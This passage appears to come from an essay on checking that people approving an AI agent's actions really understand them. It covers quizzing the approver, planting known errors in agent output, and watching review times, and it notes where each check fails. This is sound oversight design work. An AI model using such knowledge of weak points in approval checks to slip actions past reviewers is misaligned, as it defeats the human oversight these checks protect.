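The last safeguard is for the engineer to test the approver before the system accepts her decision. The engineer would ask her about the three things she must know to make an informed decision. At half a minute per answer, this takes 90 seconds, and it might well catch a director who types "approved" forty seconds after being paged.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer finds them. This would suit a rehearsal, where the company could also time how long the director takes to find an error in a briefing. In a real incident, a planted error could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. They suggest watching for approvers whose reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same, but a director called twice a year will do too few reviews to show a trend.

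Questions about a briefing test only whether the engineer has understood it, so she can answer them all correctly even when the briefing is wrong. People who had a table of changes beside their simulated radar could nearly copy their answers from it. At least one question should therefore need an answer from another source, such as how much data the network record shows leaving in the past five minutes, which the engineer can look up while she reads.
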